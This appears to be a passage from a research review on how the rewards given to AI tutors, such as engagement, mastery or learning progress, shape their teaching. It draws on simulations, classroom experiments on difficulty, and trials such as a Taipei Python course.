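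The engagement tutor may not have learned its task well. The 53 points above imply that the mixture tutor collected about 177 points of engagement reward per session before weighting, while the engagement tutor collected 149. A tutor that had fully learned to maximise engagement should not collect less engagement reward than one that was also rewarded for other things. The published ratios of engagement reward to mastery reward, 16.3 for the mixture and 10.5 for pure engagement, also suggest incomplete learning. If encouragement always delivered its full boost, a tutor that did nothing else would have earned 360 points per session. The boost may well shrink in some states, but the engagement tutor clearly could have collected more reward. Its encouragement rate of 25.8 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much encouragement an engagement reward would produce with better training.

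The other possible explanation is chance. The gap between 25.8 and 32.6 per cent is 306 of the 4,500 decisions, or roughly two of the 30 sessions, so two extra sessions in which the tutor did almost nothing but encourage the student would produce it.

Sessions like that did occur in a related run, in which Olukola and Rahimi kept the mixture reward but removed the minimum on cognitive demand from their restricted tutor. Some sessions consisted almost entirely of one action. Out of 150 actions, the tutor gave 137 simple explanations in one session, 140 worked examples in another and 133 encouragements in a third. They suggest that the tutor kept repeating whichever action had earned the most reward early on. The bonus for seldom-tried actions should guard against this but was evidently too weak. If the tutor starts each session untrained, it has only about 19 tries per action to learn from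 124 inputs, even if it divides them equally.

Olukola and Rahimi do not report how much the share of encouragement varied between sessions, so the gap can't be tested properly. It would be at least twice its standard error only if the share had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points or less. If three sessions in ten were all encouragement and the rest had none, the standard deviation would be 46 points and the gap's standard error would be 12 points, which is larger than the gap. The learning gains also suggest that sessions varied considerably, since the standard deviation of the gains was about half the mean under both the engagement reward and the mixture. The safest reading is that adding mastery to the reward did not reliably reduce encouragement, and the evidence that it increased encouragement is weak.

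### How much the simulation decided in advance

Every SmartTutor session has a fixed length, so encouragement can't prolong a session by keeping a student from quitting, and a bandit would not account for that benefit even if it existed. The engagement result therefore follows almost directly from the design. The experiment does add evidence about the mixed reward, because that result depended on the relative sizes of quantities that a designer could easily misjudge.

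In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi tested a tutor that plans ahead. The small version of their simulation has five concepts in a chain and five steps per episode. One action earns 1.0 for engagement and teaches nothing. Teaching a concept that the student is ready for earns 0.6 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The unrestricted tutor, with a discount factor of 0.99, chose the action that teaches nothing 93 per cent of the time.

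However, this doesn't show that planning fails to help, because the reward for teaching in the five-concept chain stays at 0.6 however much the student has learned. This matches the case in the earlier two-action model where $b$ is zero and no planning horizon is long enough. A fairer test would let mastery raise later engagement and vary the size of that effect.

*MC-CPO* also tests different weights for mastery in a simulation with 25 concepts. The tutor's reward was engagement plus the gain in mastery multiplied by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 5.0. The results were the same for every weight, with an average return of 34.79, the same as for engagement alone. Olukola and Rahimi explain that mastery gains at each step were so close to zero that multiplying them made no practical difference. They conclude that adding terms to the reward may not work when learning is slow.

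However, the 25-concept test weighted mastery at most 5 times as heavily as engagement. SmartTutor's mixture, once its multipliers are included, rewards a unit of mastery about 56 times as much as a unit of engagement, and that was still too little. With a typical SmartTutor mastery gain of 0.01, a weight of 5 would add only 0.05 to the reward. The test therefore doesn't show whether a much larger weight would have changed the tutor's behaviour.

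The mastery-only tutor depended on the simulator in another way. It preferred explanations to exercises, although the ICAP framework suggests that students learn more when they produce something themselves. A tutor rewarded directly for mastery should pick whatever raises mastery most, so either the simulated students learned more reliably from explanations or the tutor had not tried exercises enough. The first would be an assumption built into the students. A tutor that mostly explains does well on the simulator's own measure of learning, but its score on the cognitive-demand scale is just below 0.4, the level that Olukola and Rahimi treat as the start of active engagement. The simulation can't show which measure better predicts what a real student would learn.

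The simulator also sets how much each action raises mastery, so this tutor, unlike a real one, couldn't earn reward by asking easy questions to inflate an estimate of mastery. Even an accurate measure of gain may not favour one teaching method over another. *The Assistance Dilemma* reports that one language-model tutor gave the solution in 61 per cent of dialogues but produced the same simulated learning gain as a tutor trained to hold back.

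### Other simulations that change the reward

Few independent simulations vary a tutor's reward and then examine how it teaches. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It simulates a course with lectures, exams and optional tutoring. The tutor earns reward for the student's grade and for a pass at the end, plus a small immediate reward for the free time the student has left. The free-time reward favours leaving students alone, so it is not an engagement reward, but it creates a similar choice between immediate reward and learning that counts later.

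Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on free time from 0.0001 to 0.05. The learned tutor was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the long-term reward of each action, so unlike SmartTutor it could plan. They compared it with a simple rule that stops tutoring once the student's mastery reaches a set limit, such as 85 per cent.

| Weight on free time | Pass rate, learned tutor | Pass rate, simple rule | Pass rate, no tutoring |
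|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 80.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.4% | 99.4% | 81.1% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.3% | 99.4% | 82.5% |

Raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 made almost no difference, but raising it further to 0.05 roughly tripled the failure rate, from 1.6 to 4.7 per cent. At the highest weight, the learned tutor earned more reward than the simple rule (1.32 against 1.26), but fewer of its students passed. Never tutoring anyone earned 1.31, even though more than one student in six failed. Jiang and colleagues observe that the learned tutors tended to collect free time first and put off tutoring.

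Free time benefits students, so a designer might accept this trade, and the tutor was not necessarily hacking its reward. The result is more useful as a warning about weights, because a designer who had tried only the lower values would have concluded that the weight hardly mattered. The true decline may be steeper than the table shows, because training was unstable and Jiang and colleagues selected the best version of each tutor partly by its pass rate. These figures come from a course with a single concept, in which the tutor could see the student's mastery exactly.

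A reward based only on learning can still push a tutor towards one kind of teaching. In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, the vocabulary simulation based on app records, the tutor is normally rewarded both when the learner learns new words and when their memory of old ones gets stronger. The researchers removed the second part of the reward and followed one simulated learner through the 28-day course. By day 7, the altered tutor had introduced 326 words, compared with 288 for the full version. But the learner forgot many of them, and the tutor had to spend much of the second half on review. By the end, it had covered 691 words instead of 781, and the learner scored 51.8 on the final test instead of 63.2.

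Another version of that tutor did not account for the chance that the learner would leave. It set many new and difficult words in the first days, and the simulated learner dropped out. The full tutor began with easier words and raised the difficulty over the course. SmartTutor's mixture adds engagement to mastery, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. In the full tutor, by contrast, engagement counts only for the learning that follows, so easy work was useful mainly as a way to reach harder work. This comparison also follows a single simulated learner, so it illustrates the behaviour but does not measure how common it is.

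*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), a work in progress, offers weaker evidence. A simulated tutor chose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing, with a reward of 1 for each correct quiz answer, a penalty of 1 for each step and a bonus of 500 when the student had mastered everything. It chose quizzes 36 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an even split. Hallmark attributes the excess to the immediate reward for correct answers. That is possible, but the excess is small and the study had no second reward for comparison. The mastery bonus was also far larger than the reward for a correct answer. With the discount factor of 0.9 and about 25 steps to go, delaying the bonus by one step reduces its value to the tutor by roughly 4 points, so the single point for a correct answer would mostly matter when two actions would otherwise lead to mastery about equally fast.

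## Do learners stay longer when the work is easier, and do they learn less?

Olukola and Rahimi wrote the formulas for SmartTutor's simulated students so that the one action that taught them nothing raised their engagement the most. Experiments with real learners, in which researchers rather than a learning agent set the difficulty, give this assumption some support. People usually kept going longer in one sitting when the work was easier. They sometimes learned less from each attempt, but they also made more of them, so the effect on total learning differs between experiments.

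### A number-line game

Many game designers believe that people play longest when a game is moderately hard. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, call this the inverted-U hypothesis, after the shape of the graph it predicts. An observational study of online chess gave it some support, as players reported enjoying games most when they had about a 20 per cent chance of beating their opponent.

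Lomas and colleagues tested the idea with Battleship Numberline, a game about placing numbers on a line. In one version, players see a ship on the line and type the number for its position. In the other, they see a number that gives a hidden submarine's position and click that place on the line. A bomb then falls on the chosen spot and hits the target if the estimate is close enough. Nobody wins or loses, and players can stop at any time. Most played during school hours through BrainPOP, a website popular with teachers of grades 4 to 8.

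In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned one of three target sizes to each of 10,478 play sessions. The questions were the same, but the game accepted larger errors when the target was larger.

| Largest error that still hits (share of the line) | Success rate | Attempts per session | Seconds per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29% | 12.6 | 60.9 |
| 5% | 43% | 14.6 | 66.5 |
| 10% | 63% | 17.0 | 71.6 |

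Players given the largest targets made 34 per cent more attempts and played for 18 per cent longer than those given the smallest. Sessions were short, so this amounts to about four more attempts and eleven more seconds. Playing time varied widely at every target size, so the difference in time is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Average accuracy was about 79 per cent for all three sizes, so larger targets did not seem to make players careless.

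Whether ships or submarines were more engaging depends on how engagement is measured. Players made more attempts at submarines (17.0 against 12.2) but spent more time on ships (73 seconds against 60), since typing takes longer than clicking. A tutor would therefore choose submarines if it were rewarded for attempts, but ships if it were rewarded for time.

Players missed even the largest targets more than a third of the time, so the game may never have been too easy. The second experiment, with 69,642 sessions, therefore included targets as wide as 40 per cent of the line. It also varied the time limit, the set of numbers and the order of questions, and began with a four-question test of ability. Players again stayed longer with larger targets, and also with longer time limits. Lomas and colleagues found no point at which making the game easier shortened play, although they had too little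 data on success rates above 90 per cent to rule out such a point.

Success only partly explained how long people played. When the game immediately repeated a question that a player had missed, success rates rose but people played barely any longer. Stronger players played longer with a varied set of 45 fractions than with an easier set of 15. Lomas and colleagues suggest that variety makes the game more engaging. If so, a tutor could use variety to keep students interested without making the work easier.

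### Slower learning with larger targets

To measure learning, Lomas and colleagues first calculated the error of each estimate, meaning its distance from the correct position divided by the length of the line. They then looked at how quickly this error fell with the logarithm of the number of attempts, since early practice usually brings more improvement than later practice. In simplified form, the error at attempt $n$ is

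$$E(n) = a - k\log n$$

where $a$ is the initial error and $k$ is the learning rate. The researchers compared learning rates over the first 30 attempts of 1,392 players in the second experiment. All of these players had made more than 30 attempts at placing decimals, with the questions in random order. Error fell more slowly with larger targets ($p = 0.02$ for the interaction between target size and practice).

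This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about playing time. Players in the first experiment made about 15 attempts on average, so those who made more than 30 were unusually persistent. Those who persisted with small targets may also have differed from those who persisted with large ones, in which case random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. For example, weaker players improved faster, so having more of them in the small-target group could have produced the result. Lomas and colleagues checked this and found that the share of weaker players differed by only 2 percentage points between conditions. The check does not cover motivation, and because the players were anonymous, the researchers had little way to find out why they stayed or left. Players could also quit and restart to get a different version.

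Lomas and colleagues also concede that large and small targets may call for different kinds of learning. A player whose target covers 40 per cent of the line can hit it with an estimate that is off by 20 per cent, so they have little reason to aim more precisely. Their error might then fall slowly even as their understanding of decimals improves. Giving everyone the same small targets at the end would have helped show whether players with large targets had learned less or had just been aiming less precisely.

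A lower learning rate also doesn't have to mean less learning in total. Under the formula above, a player's total improvement after $n$ attempts is $k\log n$. If we take the average session lengths from the first experiment, the extra attempts with large targets increase the logarithm by a factor of

$$\frac{\log 17.0}{\log 12.6} \approx 1.12$$

Large targets would therefore produce less total learning only if they cut the learning rate by more than about 11 per cent, or by more than 26 per cent if every attempt taught the same amount. This rough calculation treats every session as average, but it shows why the experiment does not establish which target size taught players more overall.

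### When players choose the difficulty

The first two experiments assigned the difficulty without telling players how hard their version was. In a follow-up covering 10,472 sessions of an online educational game, Lomas and colleagues (*Is Difficulty Overrated?*, 2017) assigned some players a level at random and let others choose. The easiest levels were the most motivating when the game assigned them, but moderately difficult levels were the most motivating when players chose for themselves.

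Choosing a challenge may make people more willing to persist with it. But because players chose their own levels, those who picked moderate ones may also have been keener or more skilled to begin with, and the result can't separate these explanations. It still suggests caution about applying the finding that easy work is best to a tutor that lets students choose. Papoušek and Pelánek (2017), in *Evaluation of Learners' Adjustment of Question Difficulty in Adaptive Practice of Facts*, let learners adjust the difficulty in a geography program, reasoning that no single level may suit everyone.

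*Is Difficulty Overrated?* also tested novelty and suspense. In 5,065 sessions, a moderate amount of novelty worked best, and in another 6,511, close games increased motivation. Khajah, Mozer and colleagues had less success with a similar idea in a fractions program, described in *Boosting Engagement With Educational Software Using Near Wins*. They randomly raised some displayed scores to just below the threshold for the next star, so that students seemed to have narrowly missed it. Among 5,953 students, these artificial near misses did not reliably make students more likely to repeat a lesson. The researchers measured engagement and assumed that more of it leads to more learning, so even a positive result would not have shown that students learned more.

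### When easier work leads to more practice

Easier work can sometimes teach more in total, if it persuades students to do enough of it, and frequent failure drives some of them away. In *Three Strikes and Who is Out?*, Johansson, Hofman and colleagues analysed practice records from over 200,000 primary-school pupils and found that several errors in a row strongly increased the chance of quitting, though pupils varied widely in how they reacted. Even a tutor rewarded only for learning should sometimes set easier work, as the earlier calculation about departing students illustrated.

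The best support for easier work comes from Math Garden, an arithmetic program that adjusts its problems to each child's ability. *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety* (Jansen, Louwerse and colleagues, 2013) reports a six-week study of 207 children in grades 3 to 6. Three groups used the program, with target success rates of 60, 75 or 90 per cent, and a control group did not. Only the groups that used the program improved in maths. The higher the success rate, the more problems the children attempted and the more they improved.

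Jansen and colleagues propose that success leads children to practise more, which improves their performance. Reduced anxiety does not explain the difference, because anxiety fell equally in all the groups, including the control group. *How to Continue?* (2023), a later study of the same program, describes the 2013 improvement as "mediated" by the number of problems attempted, meaning that the extra practice statistically accounted for it. But although the researchers set the success rate, the children decided how much to practise, and those who were improving quickly for other reasons may have been more willing to continue.

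*How to Continue?* found a similar link among 376 fifth-grade students in Germany, where those who practised more subtraction problems improved more at subtraction. Here, too, students partly chose how much to practise. The benefit of spending more time with a program also depends on how well it teaches. The paper cites three meta-analyses of educational technology and games in maths, with average effects of 0.37, 0.13 and 0.05 standard deviations, the last of which was not statistically significant.

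The Math Garden result supports making exercises easier when this leads students to do more of them. It does not justify a tutor that mostly encourages, because even children with a 90 per cent success rate were solving arithmetic problems suited to their ability. SmartTutor's engagement-rewarded tutor largely replaced exercises with encouragement, hints and worked examples. This may keep students in a session for as long as easier exercises would, but it does not give them more practice.

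Discouraging students from avoiding work also does not necessarily make them learn more. *Combating effort avoidance in computer adaptive practicing* describes an experiment with over 150,000 participants in a practice system for primary schools. The researchers made the button for skipping a problem available immediately or after 3, 6 or 9 seconds. After 14 weeks, the delay had made no difference to learning on average, though the researchers caution that a longer trial might find an effect.

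### The first ten questions and the next visit

Harder work had better results in a geography experiment when researchers looked beyond the first few minutes. Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek (2016), in *Evaluation of the Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning*, studied roughly 37,000 users of an open website for learning the names and locations of places. They randomly assigned each user to a version that aimed for an error rate of 5, 20, 35 or 50 per cent. The site then chose places and answer options to match that rate.

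| Target error rate | Still answering after 10 questions | Returned after more than 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 16.0% |
| 35% | 84.0% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 81.2% | 16.8% |

Easy questions kept more people at the start, but after 100 questions about 26 per cent remained in every group. People given harder questions were slightly more likely to return another day. The gap between the easiest and hardest versions was 1.6 percentage points, about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

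A tutor rewarded for keeping users through the first ten questions would choose the easiest version, while one rewarded only for return visits would choose the hardest. The hardest version led by 1.6 points on return visits, and the easiest led by 8.0 points on staying past the tenth question, so a reward that counted both would favour the hardest only if a return visit were worth more than about five times as much as staying. In terms of the earlier two-action model, harder work can bring later engagement, but a designer would have to measure that engagement and give it enough weight.

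Many users found the easiest questions too easy. After 30 answers, the site asked them to rate the difficulty. In the 35 per cent group, 66 per cent of ratings were "appropriate", compared with 55 per cent in the 5 per cent group, where another 35 per cent were "too easy". These ratings probably understate dissatisfaction with hard questions, because people who had already left in frustration could not answer.

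To measure learning, Papoušek and colleagues chose every tenth question at random and showed it without answer options, whatever the user's group. This let them compare the groups on questions of similar difficulty. They fitted the error rate on these questions to the curve $ax^{-k}$, where $x$ is the number of attempts, $a$ the initial error rate and $k$ the learning rate. The 5 per cent group learned most slowly, and the other three differed only slightly. The pattern remained when they counted only answers given after a break of at least 10 hours.

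Some of the gap may come from differences between the users who stayed and those who left. For the map of European countries, users in the 5 per cent group who stayed longer had started with less knowledge, perhaps because those who knew more found the questions dull and left. The small differences among the harder groups are also hard to interpret, because their actual error rates became similar after about 40 questions on most maps. The experiment is therefore better evidence against very easy questions than for very hard ones.

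Papoušek and colleagues note that their findings contrast with those from Math Garden, and suggest that learning facts may differ from learning arithmetic procedures. Jansen and colleagues measured total improvement over six weeks, including any benefit from extra practice, while Papoušek and colleagues compared improvement per attempt. Easier work could do better on the first measure and worse on the second. Even the easiest Math Garden setting allowed 10 per cent errors, twice the lowest target on the geography site. Both results would make sense if moderately easy work encouraged useful practice and nearly error-free work mostly repeated what people already knew.

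Papoušek and colleagues recommend that their own site start with easy questions to attract people and then move to harder ones. They also warn against judging an educational system by short-term engagement just because it is quick to measure.

### Difficulty that helps learning but feels worse

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term *desirable difficulties* in the 1990s for conditions that make practice harder or slower but help people later remember and use what they have learned. Examples include spreading practice over time, mixing different kinds of problem and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or try to recall it. Students who reread the passage remembered more than the others after five minutes (81 per cent against 75) but less after a week (42 per cent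 against 56).

A tutor judged on how students perform five minutes later would therefore choose rereading. But harder work is not always better, because a difficulty is desirable only if it prompts useful thinking and the student knows enough to overcome it. A smaller target in Battleship Numberline mainly makes the marking stricter, so it is not an obvious example of a desirable difficulty.

Students may also judge their own learning badly. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared active classes with lectures in physics courses at Harvard University. Each of the 149 students attended one active class and one lecture, on different topics and in random order. Both formats used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the active class, students worked on each problem in small groups for about five minutes before the instructor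 spent five minutes on the solution (Deslauriers, 2020, *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*). In the lecture, the instructor explained the solution for the full ten minutes.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students also felt they had learned more when they thought the instructor taught effectively, which they mostly took to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation makes people overestimate how much they understand, and that students mistake the effort of solving a problem for a sign of poor learning. Students took the test at the end of class,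 so it does not show how much they remembered later.

*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar difference across courses. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5 per cent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. This is only an association, since the classes may have differed in other ways.

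But active work does not always feel worse. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with 146 second-year medical students. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test after the interactive class than after the lecture, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. The extra learning was concentrated among students with weaker grades. For those in the upper half, the estimated gain was only 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

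The medical students had already done team-based work in their first year, and they discussed each multiple-choice question for only a minute or two. The physics students spent longer on problems they didn't initially know how to solve. Either difference might explain why one group disliked active work and the other enjoyed it, but neither experiment tested this. A tutor rewarded for how much students felt they had learned would have chosen the lecture in the physics course and the interactive class in the medical school, although students learned more from active work in both.

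## What have tutors with different rewards done with real students?

In the experiments on difficulty, researchers decided how hard the work would be. Other trials let a learning algorithm make such decisions to maximise a reward. Some of these algorithms raised what their reward measured, such as speed or progress through a game. It is harder to say how rewarding engagement affects what students learn, because only trials with rewards less like engagement tested learning.

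### A reward for quick answers

Beck et al. (2000), in *ADVISOR*, added a learning agent to AnimalWatch, an arithmetic tutor for schoolchildren. The agent aimed to choose teaching actions that kept the time per problem short. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports, in a survey of earlier work, that the trial involved 97 sixth-grade pupils and that the agent did significantly better on time than a comparison designed by human experts.

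A short solution time can be a sign of skill. A pupil who needs 60 seconds to add two fractions may need only 40 after practice. But the agent would get the same improvement by setting whole-number sums that already take 40 seconds, or by giving a hint that contains most of the answer. The survey reports time as the outcome, with no test score, so the result does not show whether pupils learned more. Easy work can increase rewards for both speed and long sessions, since it shortens each problem and, in the number-line game, also kept players going longer.

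### A reward for progress through a game

Refraction is a puzzle game in which players split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. More than 500,000 people have played it, but many online players leave early. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent trained to keep them playing longer by choosing which concept each player should meet next. The agent chose six times from seven concepts, each taught in two to four levels, so it could leave one out. The researchers ruled out orders that put an advanced level before its tutorial.

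The agent earned 1 point for each concept that a player completed after the first. The researchers considered a final test impractical because players could quit at any time. They argue that students cannot learn without first being engaged, and that completing a set of levels takes some mastery. But they acknowledge that players can eventually get through most levels by trial and error, which is one reason the first concept earned nothing.

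The agent learned from the records of 11,300 players who had received the concepts in random order on BrainPOP, the website that also hosted the number-line game. With data from random orders, researchers can use *importance sampling* to estimate how a new policy would perform before anyone uses it. If a concept came up a quarter of the time in the random data and the new policy would always pick it, each session in which it came up counts four times. The estimates are noisy because few sessions match the new policy through all six choices.

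Mandel and colleagues wanted to maximise the total number of concepts completed, without discounting. But they trained the agent with a discount factor of 0.5, because its long-term predictions were unreliable with so little data. At that rate, a concept completed three steps later counts for an eighth as much. A tutor can therefore favour short-term gains because data is scarce, even if its designers care about the long term. Modelling the players with 15 or 20 hidden states instead of 10 predicted their behaviour better, but the resulting policy had a lower estimated reward.

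The researchers then tested the agent on 2,000 new players in four equal groups. One group followed the agent's choices, one a random order and one the game designers' order. The last group followed the best fixed order the researchers could extract from the agent's policy.

Players with the agent earned 32 per cent more reward than those with the random order or the designers' order, a difference of 0.38 concepts, or about one level. These figures imply that players with the agent completed about 1.6 of the five concepts that counted, compared with about 1.2 in the other two groups. The extracted fixed order did not do significantly better than the random one, which suggests that adapting to each player helped.

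The agent chose between two orders depending on how well a player did in the introductory levels. It seems to have moved strong players on to halves, which involve mathematics, and weak players to spatial reasoning, which does not, though Mandel and colleagues could not confirm this precisely. If so, an algorithm rewarded for keeping players going gave the weaker ones less mathematics at first, which is the closest any of these trials comes to SmartTutor's behaviour.

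That choice may still have been good for them. A beginner who first learns to steer the lasers may find the fractions less frustrating, and the agent could postpone most of the mathematics but not remove it. However, players completed so few concepts that some who began with spatial reasoning probably left before doing much work on fractions. A short fractions test for a random sample of players would have helped show whether they gained or lost.

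Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) also used learning algorithms to improve a game. In two experiments reported in *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, they compared bandits with random assignment for choosing among designs. Bandits give fewer people the poorly performing designs, an ethical advantage in a large educational experiment. But the researchers conclude that people must stay involved to make sure the system optimises the right metric. In the number-line game, for example, a bandit rewarded for playing time would have favoured the largest targets, even if players learned more from smaller ones.

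### Rewards for learning gain and learning progress

Min Chi's group at North Carolina State University has trained tutors on what students learn between a test before the lesson and another after it. A common measure is the *normalised learning gain*,

$$\frac{\text{post-test} - \text{pre-test}}{1 - \text{pre-test}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A student who goes from 60 to 80 per cent has a gain of 0.5. The tutor finds out only after the final test, so it faces the credit-assignment problem in full.

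*Improving Student Learning Through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Induced Pedagogical Policies* (Zhou, 2020) describes several classroom studies with Pyrenees, a probability tutor from Zhou's group. For each problem, the tutor could show a worked example or ask the student to solve the problem. Within a problem, it could ask the student for the next step or provide it. Both choices affect how much thinking the student has to do.

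In one study, Zhou trained one policy to make decisions about whole problems and another to make decisions about single steps. Neither did significantly better than policies that chose at random between reasonable options. Zhou then trained a hierarchical policy to make both kinds of decision, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate how much each earlier decision had contributed to the delayed reward. Students learned significantly more with this policy than with either a learned or a random policy that controlled only the steps.

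The hierarchical tutor also had more options than the tutors it beat, which may explain part of its advantage. But in an earlier set of studies, Zhou found no overall difference between tutors that controlled problems, steps or both when the tutors made their decisions at random, which makes this explanation less likely.

The survey by Chung and colleagues includes seven trials from Chi's group, in probability, logic and related mathematics. Three found a significant improvement in test scores, one found it only for students with little prior knowledge, and three found none. Six of the seven compared the tutor with random choices, a fairly weak baseline. The seventh compared it with an order of rising difficulty and found no significant improvement.

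Benjamin Clément, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues in France instead used bandits rewarded for *learning progress*, which is roughly a pupil's recent success rate on a type of exercise minus their earlier success rate. Suppose a pupil's success rate has stayed at 95 per cent on simple sums, risen from 30 to 60 per cent on sums with carrying, and stayed at zero on decimals. The bandit receives a reward of 0.30 for carrying and nothing for the other two. Once a pupil has mastered an exercise, repeating it brings the bandit no more reward, whereas it would if the bandit were rewarded for correct answers.

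Both of this group's trials in the survey compared the bandit with a sequence designed by human experts. The first, published in 2015, involved 400 children aged 7 to 8 and had mixed results on test scores. The second, from 2024, involved 265 second-grade pupils and found a significant improvement. These trials are better evidence than a comparison with random choices, because a school could use the experts' sequence instead of the bandit.

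### The record across trials

A 2019 review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill found that learned teaching policies significantly outperformed their comparisons in over half of the studies. They had done best where designers constrained them with theories of how people learn. Chung and colleagues started from that review and added newer trials, for a total of 31. Sorting these by what the researchers measured reveals a difference:

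| Outcome measured | Trials | Significant improvement | Mixed or conditional | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, completion or concepts completed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Test scores or accuracy | 27 | 11 | 4 | 12 |

Time and completion seem easier to improve than test scores. That fits the earlier argument that learning is harder to detect than engagement, although four trials are too few to establish a success rate. The trials in the second row also differ in what they tested. Several compared a whole tutoring program with an existing curriculum, and some of those also provided extra teacher training. The survey set out to exclude studies that adapted only the style of teaching, so it contains little about choices like SmartTutor's between encouraging a student and setting an exercise.

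Four of the trials compared an adaptive tutor with a planned order of rising or spiralling difficulty, and none found a significant gain in test scores. They were small, with 69 to 212 participants. Even the largest would have needed a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations to reach significance, so these trials could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### The Taipei trial

Chung and colleagues ran a much larger trial of this kind. In early 2025, 1,047 students at ten high schools in Taipei began a five-month Python course. They all had the same video lectures and chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers away. Each of the ten modules typically had 15 homework problems from a bank of 40, and students had to solve each problem before moving on. Half of the students, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty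 of the next problem from four levels.

Both groups also had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per student in every module, which left room for at most nine easy ones out of 15. In the researchers' simulations, the fixed order had exactly nine easy problems followed by two at each higher level. If the real course used the same order, the control group did the minimum number of harder problems, and the algorithm could only assign the same number or more.

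To choose a level, the algorithm had to estimate each student's skill. Students could resubmit a program until it worked, so a correct final answer was weak evidence of skill. The algorithm instead used a language model to count meaningful attempts, leaving out those that only fixed a typo or changed the spacing. This count explained 14 per cent of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8 per cent for the raw number of submissions.

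Although the main text describes the algorithm as seeking the highest performance, the appendix gives a more specific reward. The tutor earned 1 point for a problem at the level judged right for the student's estimated skill, and lost 0.25 for each level that it was off. The right level depended on $x$, the share of possible improvement within the module that the student had still to make. It was easy while $x$ was above 0.6, medium down to 0.4, hard down to 0.2 and very hard after that. The researchers assumed that each problem reduced $x$ according to

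$$x_{\text{new}} = x\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a)}$$

where $\tau$ is the student's learning speed and $a$ is the difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Starting from $x = 1$, a tutor that always matched the right level would proceed like this:

| Learning speed $\tau$ | Easy problems | Medium | Hard | First very hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (slowest) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10th |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5th |
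| 0.5 (fastest) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3rd |

In this model $x$ never rises, so the right level never falls. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, likewise told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that students stayed at the same level or moved up. The tutor could earn full reward for easy problems only near the start of a module.

A different weakness of the reward appeared in simulation. A neural-network tutor trained on it learned to set the hardest problems all the time, and the researchers had to strengthen the penalty for starting too hard. The formula suggests that the tutor learned this because a discouraging start barely lowered its score. Simulated students never gave up, and for a student with $\tau = 0.3$, a tutor that sets 15 very hard problems loses 0.75 points on the first and 0.25 on the second, then matches the right level every time, for a total of 14 points out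 of 15. The Taipei students had a different algorithm, which planned ahead using the model of each student.

### Exam results

At the end of the course, students took a handwritten exam without devices. In the main analysis of 770 students, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the control group after adjustment for background, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. Before adjustment, the adaptive group averaged 35.5 points out of 100 and the control group averaged 31.8.

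The result depends somewhat on which students are included. As planned in advance, the researchers left out 94 students who dropped out or missed the exam and 29 flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year students on an accelerated course, because the algorithm started working only about halfway through it. That is a sensible reason, but with those 154 included, the unadjusted difference falls from 0.156 to 0.116 and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

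Chung and colleagues equate the gain of 0.15 standard deviations with six to nine months of schooling, based on the 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations that students in high-performing school systems gain in a year. But those yearly gains come from a framework for comparing school systems, and this exam covered a single course, so the two are not directly comparable. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate."

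Beginners in Python gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some experience gained almost nothing (0.008). The difference between the effects was not quite significant ($p = 0.066$), so the trial only suggests that beginners benefit more.

### Did longer practice cause the gain?

The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but students in the adaptive group spent roughly three minutes longer on each. They practised for about an hour per module, according to The Hechinger Report, while the control group practised for half an hour or less. Students in the adaptive group also made more attempts, and a language model rated their conversations with the chatbot as more productive, with more requests for explanations and fewer for answers.

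Chung and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the exam gain came through this extra effort. They estimated how much the adaptive order increased time on the platform, and how strongly time predicted exam scores among students with the same assignment and similar backgrounds. They combined the two to estimate how much of the gain came through time, then did the same for attempts.

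| Measure of engagement | Gain through this measure (SD) | Remaining gain (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 0.185 | −0.030 |
| Total attempts | 0.149 | 0.003 |

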